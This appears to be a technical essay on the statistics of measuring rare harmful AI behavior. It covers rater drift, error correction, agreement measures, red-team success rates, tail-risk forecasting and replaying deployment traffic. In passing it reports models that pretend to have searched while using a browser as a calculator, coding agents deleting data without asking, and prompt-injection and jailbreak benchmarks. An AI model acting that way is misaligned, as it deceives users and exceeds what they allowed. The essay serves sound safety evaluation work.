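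The researchers repeated the experiment with 48 people, using invented shapes called "Boubas" (rounded) and "Kikis" (bumpy). People who started without feedback showed the same results as before. Those who started with feedback stayed strict after it stopped, and their category did not widen. Practice with feedback may therefore affect a rater's decisions well after the feedback stops.

Feedback also brought people mostly into agreement on where to draw the line between blue and purple, which varied from person to person without it. If a team stops giving feedback in order to reduce misses, its raters might each apply a slightly different definition.

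Later experiments provide stronger evidence that people who get feedback miss more rare cases than that people without feedback widen the category. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 people who got feedback missed more Ts when they were rare. The 98 who got no feedback did not reliably miss more when Ts were rare, but they raised more false alarms, which resembles a widening category. Caruso and colleagues found that the rise in thresholds was larger in studies with feedback after every answer, though the estimate was imprecise. They also describe experiments on road hazards and on blood cells in which people without feedback showed neither bias. Lyu and colleagues mention the same result for fingerprint examiners.

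Feedback is not necessary for the prevalence effect either. The Vanderbilt students had no feedback after practice, and still missed half the blasts at 10% prevalence. Radiologists seldom learn promptly whether they were right about a mammogram, and they missed more cancers in normal work. Like people who get feedback, both groups knew how rare the cases were, the students because the researchers told them and the radiologists from experience. The most plausible explanation is that people become stricter when they are confident that cases are rare, and that feedback is one way they become confident.

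This does not explain everything, because Levari and colleagues told one group of students that blue dots would become less common, and the students still widened their category. But the researchers didn't tell them how rare the dots would be or that there was a correct answer. The presence of cancerous cells or hidden tools is a matter of fact, whereas the boundary of "blue" or "unethical" is partly up to the person judging. Rating harmful outputs involves both factual questions, such as whether a source exists, and questions that are largely matters of judgment, such as whether a joke is demeaning.

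### A falling rate of harmful outputs

Suppose a developer retrains a model, and the true rate of harmful responses falls from 5% to 1%. Another 10% of responses are borderline but acceptable, both before and after. Two teams label samples from each version. Members of the first team get feedback and have learned that harmful responses are rare, so their misses rise from 20% to 50%. Members of the second get no feedback and catch every harmful response, but go from flagging 10% of the borderline responses to flagging 40%. (All these numbers are illustrative, and the first team raises no false alarms.)

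| | Before | After | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 1% | 80% |
| First team, with rising misses | 4% | 0.5% | 88% |
| Second team, with a widening definition | 6% | 5% | 17% |

The first team reports a tenth of the second team's rate for the same model. The first team also overstates how well the retraining worked, while the second team could reasonably conclude that the retraining had almost failed. The second team's error matters more as the model improves. If the true rate fell to 0.1%, nearly all of the second team's flags would be borderline responses, and further improvement would barely change the total.

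Agreement between raters would not reveal either problem. If raters on a team have all seen the same stream and received the same feedback, their thresholds will tend to shift together, so they can still agree with one another.

Relabeling old responses can expose the drift. The team would keep a fixed set of responses from the first round, with both clear and borderline cases, and mix them unmarked into later rounds. Raters have started missing more if they flag fewer of the clear cases than before, and their definition has widened if they flag more of the borderline ones. The set has to be large enough that raters don't remember the items, but small enough that harmful responses don't seem common again, since that would change the thresholds the set is meant to measure.

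Alternatively, the team could shuffle samples from the old and new models together and have the same people label them in one session without knowing which model produced each one. Raters would then apply the same threshold to both models. Both rates might still be wrong, but the comparison between them would no longer depend on how raters had changed since the first round.

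## Calculating a rate from imperfect labels

If a team knows how often its raters miss cases and how often they raise false alarms, it can calculate the behavior's true rate from the number of flags. But when the behavior is rare, the result depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, and a small error in it can make the result meaningless.

If p is the prevalence, a share p of the outputs are real cases, and raters flag a share of those equal to their sensitivity. The other 1 − p are non-cases, and raters wrongly flag a share of those equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two kinds of flag gives

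measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose the true rate p is 0.1%, sensitivity is 70% and specificity is 99%. Correct flags make up 0.07% of all outputs and false flags 0.999%, so the raters report a rate of about 1.07%. That is more than ten times the true rate, even though they miss 30% of cases, because only 6.5% of their flags are correct.

Misses barely affect this total. The rater in the earlier example, who caught 90% of cases, reported 1.09%, and a rater with the same specificity who caught no cases would report 1.00%. Misses matter more when cases are common. With 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity, raters overstate any rate below about 3.2% and understate any rate above it.

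Pinterest has the same problem with its users' posts, which a language model labels every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, calculate that if 0.1% of what users see breaks a policy, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. They therefore tune the model's instructions to minimize false alarms while still catching enough violations. The threshold for flagging also has a large effect. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026), in *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, describe software for detecting mixed-up blood samples. At a realistic prevalence, between 1% and 67% of its flags would be correct, depending on the threshold.

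### Undoing the errors

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. It solves the equation above for p:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the numerator is 1.069% + 99% − 100%, or 0.069%, and the denominator is 69%. Dividing gives 0.1%, the true rate.

Suppose specificity is actually 99.2%, but the team still assumes 99%. The raters report 0.87%, and the formula returns −0.19%. If specificity is 98.8%, they report 1.27% and the formula returns 0.39%, almost four times the truth. The second result is more dangerous because it looks plausible, while a negative rate is clearly impossible.

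Dividing an error in specificity by 0.69 gives the resulting error in the corrected rate. To tell a true rate of 0.1% from zero, the team must know specificity to within about 0.07 percentage points. Estimating it that precisely with 95% confidence takes about 80,000 outputs known to be non-cases. The estimate of sensitivity can be much rougher, because assuming 60% instead of 70% changes the corrected rate only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

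Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected rate, which shows where the uncertainty comes from. Write m for the measured rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. If n outputs went through the raters, and the team estimated specificity from r known non-cases and sensitivity from k known cases, the variance is

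[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/r + p² × Se(1 − Se)/k] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With 100,000 outputs, 1,000 known non-cases and 100 known cases, the middle term contributes about 99% of the total. For a rate of 0.1%, the standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is 0.46 percentage points. Labeling another million outputs would hardly reduce this error.

Epidemiologists have had this problem with much more common conditions. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

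A disputed 2020 survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, found 50 positives among 3,330 people, or 1.5%. The test's estimated false-positive rate of 0.5% was based on two errors in 401 samples, according to *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020). The true rate of false positives could easily have been 1.5%, and *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) concludes that the data alone could not exclude a prevalence of zero. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) complain that the formula often gives negative answers and that people use it as if they knew the test's accuracy exactly.

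The same failures occur with language models that judge other models' outputs. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected the rates calculated from a judge's verdicts on whether recommended titles existed in a catalog. For the movie catalog, where specificity was estimated from three human labels, three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge found no defects in a batch of conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction cannot help there, because when the measured rate is zero, the numerator is specificity − 1, which is never positive.

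An overall accuracy figure cannot be used in place of specificity. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) reports that a model's labels for psychological risk factors matched a human's 92.4% of the time, but the researchers had deliberately included many positive examples in the sample, and they caution that the figure does not describe accuracy in the whole population. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of positive and negative examples in the sample, so it can change when those shares change.

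Estimating the difference between two model versions' rates is easier than estimating either rate. If the raters' error rates stay the same, false alarms nearly cancel when we subtract one measured rate from the other. Suppose the true rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. The raters in the example report 1.345% and then 1.069%, and dividing the difference by 0.69 gives the correct fall of 0.4 points. Assuming 99% specificity when it is really 99.2% would hardly change that answer. But people often become stricter or looser as cases grow rarer, and the raters' error rates would then differ between the two versions.

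### Why raters seem to agree

Teams often check labels by reporting how well raters agree. Suppose two raters independently label the same 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are real cases, and each rater has 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Second rater flags it | Second rater does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags it | 59 | 1,010 | 1,069 |
| First rater does not | 1,010 | 97,921 | 98,931 |
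| Total | 1,069 | 98,931 | 100,000 |

They agree on 98% of outputs. But two people who flagged 1.069% of outputs at random would also agree on almost 98%, since both would leave nearly everything unflagged. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here observed agreement is 97.98% and chance agreement is 97.88%, so kappa is only 0.045. If half the outputs were real cases, the same two raters would agree on just 78% of outputs, but kappa would rise to 0.52.

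Kappa can be negative even when raters agree on almost every output. If two raters each flag one output in 100, and they choose different ones, they agree on 98 outputs. The agreement expected by chance is 98.02, so kappa is −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, found values of −0.01 and −0.02 between a model judge and human annotators for two rare kinds of violation, and 0.85 for a third kind. It attributes the negative values largely to rarity. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* illustrates the effect with two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of those agreements were "yes", and 0.77 after the researchers rearranged the data so that "yes" and "no" were almost equally common.

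A low kappa can reflect real disagreement between raters, not just a quirk of the formula. In the table, when one rater flags an output, the other flags it too only 5.5% of the time. This matters to anyone who plans to act on individual flags, and the 98% agreement figure obscures it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa, which helps, but the four counts in the table are more useful than either.

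### OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both rates are even lower than the one in these examples. They measure signs in users rather than misbehavior by a model, but the statistical problem is the same.

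OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. In a footnote, it describes a tradeoff between precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real cases, and recall, another word for sensitivity. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

The announcement does not give the detection system's sensitivity or specificity, and neither does OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which contains scores on deliberately difficult tests. It is also unclear whether the 0.01% is a raw share of flagged messages or an estimate that the company had already corrected. If it is a raw share, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives these true rates:

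| False alarms among other messages | If sensitivity is 100% | If sensitivity is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010% | 0.020% |
| 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.010% |
| 0.009% | 0.001% | 0.002% |

The highest figure is twenty times the lowest, although specificity is above 99.99% in every row. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.005%, OpenAI would need about 60,000 messages without signs of psychosis or mania, with no false alarms among them.

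The figure for users needs its own sensitivity and specificity, because false alarms accumulate if a single flagged message is enough to count a user. With a specificity of 99.99% per message and independent errors, a healthy user who sends 20 messages a week has a 0.2% chance of at least one false alarm, nearly three times the published 0.07%. So either the system has a higher specificity, or OpenAI counts users in some other way.

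OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. These figures can't be used as the specificity in the formula, because the clinicians were judging whether the model's responses were desirable, not whether users' messages showed signs of illness, and because agreement between raters is a different measure from specificity. A specificity of 77% would mean flagging 23% of healthy users' messages, which is over two thousand times the published rate.

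### Reviewing flags and sampling the rest

A team can avoid estimating specificity by having a more careful reviewer check every flag. In the running example, 100,000 outputs produce 1,069 flags, of which the reviewer confirms 70. Checking all the flags takes about 18 hours at a minute each and establishes that the rate is at least 0.07%.

The other 30 cases are among the 98,931 unflagged outputs, about one in 3,300. If the reviewer reads a random 1,000 of these, the chance of finding no cases is 74%. If none are found, by the rule of three up to about 300 cases could remain, and the true rate in the batch could be anywhere from 0.07% to 0.37%. Reading a random 10,000 would take another 167 hours and turn up about three missed cases. Finding exactly three would narrow the range to between 0.08% and 0.16%.

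The reviewer's false alarms can make the second part unreliable. A reviewer who wrongly flags 1% of non-cases would report about 100 false cases in those 10,000 outputs, along with the three real ones. Someone else therefore needs to check every apparent case, preferably without knowing what earlier raters decided. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labeling form showed people the judge's verdict, which probably biased their answers toward it.

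*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of design on 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by a company that employs several of the researchers. A model judge flagged 800 conversations for possible suicide risk or self-harm, and the product's own safety classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80. In three of those, the chatbot had failed to offer crisis resources, which is 0.015% of the 20,000 conversations.

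Clinicians then read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the judge's verdicts. Six contained suicidal or self-harm content. The judge had flagged all six, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in each. But finding no failures in 600 conversations rules out only failure rates above 0.5%, which is over thirty times the 0.015% found by following up the judge's flags.

With only six cases, the judge's sensitivity could be as low as 54%, so Stamatis and colleagues estimate between 3 and about 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations. This assumes that the chatbot fails no more often in conversations the judge misses than in those it flags. That may be too optimistic, since the chatbot and the judge could both miss veiled language. The researchers describe one user who referred to self-harm with a private code of shapes and colors, which the safety classifier did not detect.

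The random sample also had too few non-cases, 594, to estimate specificity precisely. The judge wrongly flagged five of them, so its specificity was 99.2%, with a 95% interval from 98.1% to 99.7%. At the same threshold, it had flagged 2.24% of the conversations from December 2025. Correcting that figure gives a prevalence of 1.4%, but the uncertainty in specificity alone gives a range from 0.3% to 1.9%.

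A classifier's miss rate is the share of all true cases that it fails to flag, which can be much higher than the share of true cases among unflagged items. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used human raters to check whether AI agents' posts revealed details about their owners. The raters confirmed 463 of 600 flagged posts and found 6 disclosures among 361 unflagged ones. The paper calls the resulting 1.7% a false negative rate, but the miss rate also depends on what share of posts the classifier flagged. These results imply that it missed about 16% of disclosures if it flagged 10% of posts, and about 68% if it flagged 1%.

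### Correcting a model's labels

Several recent methods have a model, called the judge, label millions of outputs cheaply, then use a small set of human labels to correct the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the Rogan-Gladen formula, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from the human labels. They also work out when this is more precise than using the same number of human labels alone. At a true rate of 0.1%, their condition requires a judge with sensitivity and specificity of about 99.9%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, even at the mid-range rates where a judge helps most.

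The main alternative is prediction-powered inference. People label a random subset of the outputs, and the estimate is

human rate in the subset + λ × (model's rate in all outputs − model's rate in the subset)

If the model flagged unusually few outputs in the subset, the subset probably contained unusually few cases, so the second term raises the estimate. λ sets how much weight the model's flags get. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that for any fixed λ the estimate is right on average, even when the model is biased. A bad choice of λ can still make the estimate very imprecise. In the running example the best λ is about 0.065, and setting it to 1 would require ten times as many human labels as using no model for the same precision.

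According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), prediction-powered inference reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. If the model has 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity and the behavior's true rate is 0.1%, R² is 4.5%, so the method needs only about 4.5% fewer human labels.

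The table compares how many human labels are needed to measure a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.025 percentage points. Without any model, people would have to label about 16,000 random outputs, which would take 267 hours at a minute each. The model's sensitivity is 70% throughout, and the human labels are assumed to be correct.

| Model's specificity | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | Review all flags, sample the rest |
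|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 340,000 | 15,300 | 6,400 |
| 99.9% | 40,000 | 11,400 | 5,600 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 6,200 | 5,500 |

(The last column assumes that the model first labels 100,000 outputs. The first two assume that it labels an unlimited number.)

Reviewing flags takes the least human effort in every row because it concentrates that effort where the cases are. Its figures somewhat understate the effort needed, though, because the sample of unflagged outputs would contain only one or two missed cases on average, and none about a fifth of the time. A cautious team would read more unflagged outputs.

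Rogan-Gladen looks very poor in the first row, but its labels can be reused. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a team can measure a judge's errors once and apply the correction to many models, if the judge makes the same errors on all of them. Prediction-powered inference needs new human labels for each model. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference also becomes biased if cases are more common in the human-labeled set than in the outputs being measured, while Rogan-Gladen does not.

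That advantage depends on the judge treating a case the same way however common cases are. This is plausible for a model that sees one output at a time, but not for human raters, because of the prevalence effect. The advantage is also lost if the labeled cases are more obvious than those in real use. Each new judge also needs its own measurement, because sensitivity can vary between judges. In one policy area at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that the sensitivity of individual models differed by as much as 18 percentage points.

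Dobi and colleagues also reduce the number of labels by sampling risky posts more often. An existing safety model gives each post a risk score, and posts with higher scores and more views are more likely to enter the daily sample. They then weight each post to offset its chance of selection, so a post that was ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. In three policy areas, using the scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. Pinterest still labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each area, which is feasible because a model does most of the labeling.

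A team can also rely too heavily on the scores. In a simulation with a true rate of about 0.5%, moderate use of the scores narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. The most aggressive setting made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the moderate one, even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations. The interval widens because some violations have scores that make them look safe, and these are rarely sampled. For example, a team might have a stream of 10 million outputs that contains 10,000 violations, and sample only one in 10,000 of the outputs that look safe. If one of those sampled outputs is a violation, it counts as 10,000 violations and could double the estimated rate.

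## Red-team results and rates in deployment

Pinterest can sample risky posts more often and still estimate a rate, because it knows each post's chance of selection and can weight the results accordingly. A red team also looks where it expects trouble, but its results can't be weighted to estimate a rate in deployment, because nobody knows how much more common its prompts are in the test than in ordinary use.

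A red team produces a set of cases. One genuine case proves that the behavior is possible, and a developer can often fix the cause without knowing how common the behavior is. Red teams also report an attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial attempts, chosen by the testers, that were judged to have produced the unwanted behavior.

If 5% of red-team attempts succeed, and similar attempts make up 0.01% of a model's traffic, then successful attacks account for 0.0005% of all responses, or one in 200,000. Anyone who took the 5% for the rate in ordinary use would overestimate it by a factor of 10,000. If the model gives a billion responses a day, 5,000 attacks would still succeed daily.

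Ordinary prompts, which make up the other 99.99% of traffic, can also set off the behavior by accident. If they do so in 0.001% of responses, they produce twice as many cases as the attacks do, and the attack success rate doesn't measure any of these cases.

Repeated attempts also raise the measured success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of a model released in September, describes a benchmark of 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts are independent, the 8.5% figure is consistent with an average success rate per attempt anywhere from 0.6%, if attacks are equally likely to succeed in every scenario, to 8.5%, if they always succeed in a few scenarios and never in the rest.

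OpenAI has published enough data to compare results on difficult prompts with rates in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) lists both for nine kinds of disallowed content. The difficult prompts, which OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The table gives six of the nine for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026.

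| Disallowed content | Unsafe responses to difficult prompts | Rate in ChatGPT, per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

No single factor converts rates on difficult prompts into rates in use. The rate on difficult prompts was about 1,200 times the rate in use for violence, but only 61 times for sexual content. As a result, violence was 2.5 times as common as sexual content on the difficult prompts but an eighth as common in use. The model also passed every test for non-violent wrongdoing but still produced some after release. However, automated graders supplied these labels, and the rate after release was so low that a few false alarms per 100,000 responses would account for much of it.

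Selection can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI notes that its older models were bound to do worse on its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) because the attackers had designed them to beat earlier models. A new model with different weak points would look better on such a set even if it were no safer overall.

### What counts as a successful attack

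A person or program also has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model that judged the attacks.

To see how much this matters, they ran one attack on two older Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, using the 520 AdvBench prompts. Eight automated evaluators from the reviewed papers then judged the 1,040 responses. Wan labeled every response by hand and counted 48 successes. The table shows the misses and false alarms of five of the evaluators, measured against Wan's labels.

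| Evaluator | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan's labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, rating harm from 1 to 5 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no with written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The eight evaluators all agreed on 928 responses (89%), but 918 of those were failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of Wan's 48 successes, so the success rate depends mostly on responses they disputed.

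Two evaluators can also report the same rate while counting different responses. GPT-4o's ratings from 1 to 5 produced 48 successes, the same number as Wan's labels, but Wan had labeled a third of these responses as failures. OpenAI Moderation's overall rate was 5.6%, one point above Wan's 4.6%, but only 13 of the 58 responses it flagged were successes in Wan's labels.

The choice of evaluator reversed a comparison between the models. Wan's labels show almost no difference between them, but a paper could have concluded that Llama-3 resisted the attack better if it used the HarmBench classifier, or worse if it used OpenAI Moderation. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, and nearly all of those it missed were requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that Wan had not counted as successes, and 32 of them were refusals,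 mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. It scores the response without the request, so a refusal that mentions a bomb can count as a successful attack.

Changing the cutoff had a larger effect than switching between most of the evaluators. Calculating a success rate from ratings of 1 to 5 requires a cutoff for what counts as a success. Counting every rating of 3 or more gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only ratings of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3% on the same ratings. With a different GPT-4o judge, which scored from 0 to 10, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff the researchers tried, because the scores clustered at the two ends of the scale. Without the distribution of scores, a reader can't tell how much a published rate depends on the cutoff.

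Evaluators disagree partly about what harm means. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. Under Wan's written rule, whether an attack succeeded depended on the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, a response that offered steps counted as a success even if the steps would not work, but fake news had to be capable of causing harm. When a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for sauce, Wan labeled the attack a failure.

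The hand labels also have weaknesses. They come from one person who could not check every claim and was looking for something that occurred in fewer than one response in twenty, which is rare enough that people begin to miss cases. Wan and colleagues treat the labels as a reference point, not as the truth. The choice of evaluator can decide the result when successes are rare, but it did not change the ranking when the difference between attacks was large. A second attack succeeded between 66% and 97% of the time, depending on the evaluator, and all eight evaluators ranked it far above the first.

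### Forecasting from the worst queries

A team that has settled on a definition still has to extrapolate from its tests to a far larger number of real queries. Jones and colleagues extrapolate using each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to that query shows the behavior.

Their forecasts rely on a pattern in the most dangerous queries. When the highest elicitation probability expected among a set of queries is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the illustration below, the exponent goes from −4 for 100 queries to −3 for 1,000, and the forecast assumes it will keep shrinking by a quarter with each further tenfold increase.

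| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

A test that sampled one response to each of the 1,000 queries would probably not find the behavior. But the forecast implies that among a million queries, one will produce it about once in every 18 tries.

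To make the forecast, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). For high scores, they expect a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, the score that one query in n should exceed, which they convert back into a probability. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, gives some reason to expect the straight line. They can also estimate the chance of at least one failure in a whole deployment by combining the forecast for the most dangerous queries with the measured values for the rest. That chance can be high even if no single query is likely to fail.

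Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method on requests, written by a language model, for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

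A factor of ten is a generous margin, and some forecasts fell far outside it. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure are based on the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

The researchers also simplified most of these tests by computing only the model's probability of giving one particular harmful answer. This takes little compute but misses every other wording of that answer. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 real responses to each query and checked for a telltale keyword. The forecast errors in that test were much smaller, typically a factor of about 1.5. In three out of four cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

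The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source. An attacker who reads the model's refusals and adapts would break that assumption, and so would users who find a new purpose for the model. The experiments also covered deployments only up to a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would go far beyond that range.

### Making rare responses common

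For a query that rarely fails, estimating the elicitation probability by repeated sampling can take tens of thousands of responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that number with importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful responses. They sample from the copy, then weight each response by how likely the original was to write it:

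estimate = average of [h × (probability under the original / probability under the copy)]

Here h is 1 if a judge calls the response harmful and 0 if not. If the original gives a certain harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the copy gives it 20% of the time, 500 responses from the original would probably not include it, while 500 from the copy would include it about 100 times. Each of those answers gets a weight of 0.01/20, or 0.0005, so they add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate, 0.01%. Pinterest's weights work the same way.

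The method used 10 to 20 times fewer responses to produce estimates that matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. It needs access to the model's internals, which developers have but most outside testers don't.

The method also needs a very accurate judge. If the copy in the example refuses whenever it does not give the harmful answer, each refusal has a weight of about 1.25, because the original refuses about 1.25 times as often as the copy. Wrongly flagging one refusal as harmful among the 500 responses would add 0.25 percentage points to the estimate, which is 25 times the true rate.

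The judge's accuracy also matters for ordinary repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to several small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them when asked 10,000 times. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would produce at least one false flag for 63% of requests over that many samples. False flags are unlikely to explain the result, because for 82% of the requests the same judge flagged none of the 10,000 responses from another model, Olmo 3. But a judge can make almost no errors on a few hundred responses and still be too inaccurate for 10,000.

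Forecasting and importance sampling both still depend on human judgment. People choose the keyword, or the score at which a response counts as harmful, and the calculation then estimates how often the model's responses will meet that criterion. If people choose the wrong criterion, even a precise estimate will give the wrong rate for the harmful behavior.

People also choose the queries, and small differences in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to answer. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The chance was 19% for the most successful rewording, which asked how people could spread such beliefs "most potently". A tester who wrote the first version would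 have called the model safe on that topic.

Testing many wordings helps. The researchers used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst results among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But they split the requests at random, so versions of the same question will usually have landed in both groups. The result shows the method can predict how a model handles new wordings of familiar questions, which is easier than predicting how it handles new questions.

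### Replaying real work

Developers can reuse real queries instead of inventing them. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an older ChatGPT model, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had a new model write the next response. An automated grader checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the two rates. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

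For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half between models, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. When small changes were included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the later rates in deployment. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate in deployment was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product.

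Overall, replay did about as well as assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Replay did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, mostly those whose rates had changed, so it is most useful as a warning of change. Because the same grader produced both the forecast and the later rate, agreement between them can't show that either one is true. A grader that missed half of all cases would miss them both before and after release.

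Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a replay of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million.

OpenAI used a similar method for GPT-6 Astra, on tasks its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the system card gives the counts. Both models completed the final step of the same 54,218 tasks, with another model imitating the responses of outside tools. A monitor rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

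| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at level 3 or above | 73 | 34 |
| Share of tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.107% to 0.169% | 0.045% to 0.088% |

The intervals, calculated here by Wilson's method, do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The size of the reduction is less certain, and could be anywhere from 30% to 69% if the two runs are treated as separate samples. Neither model received a level 4 flag, but by the rule of three, this excludes only rates above about 0.006%.

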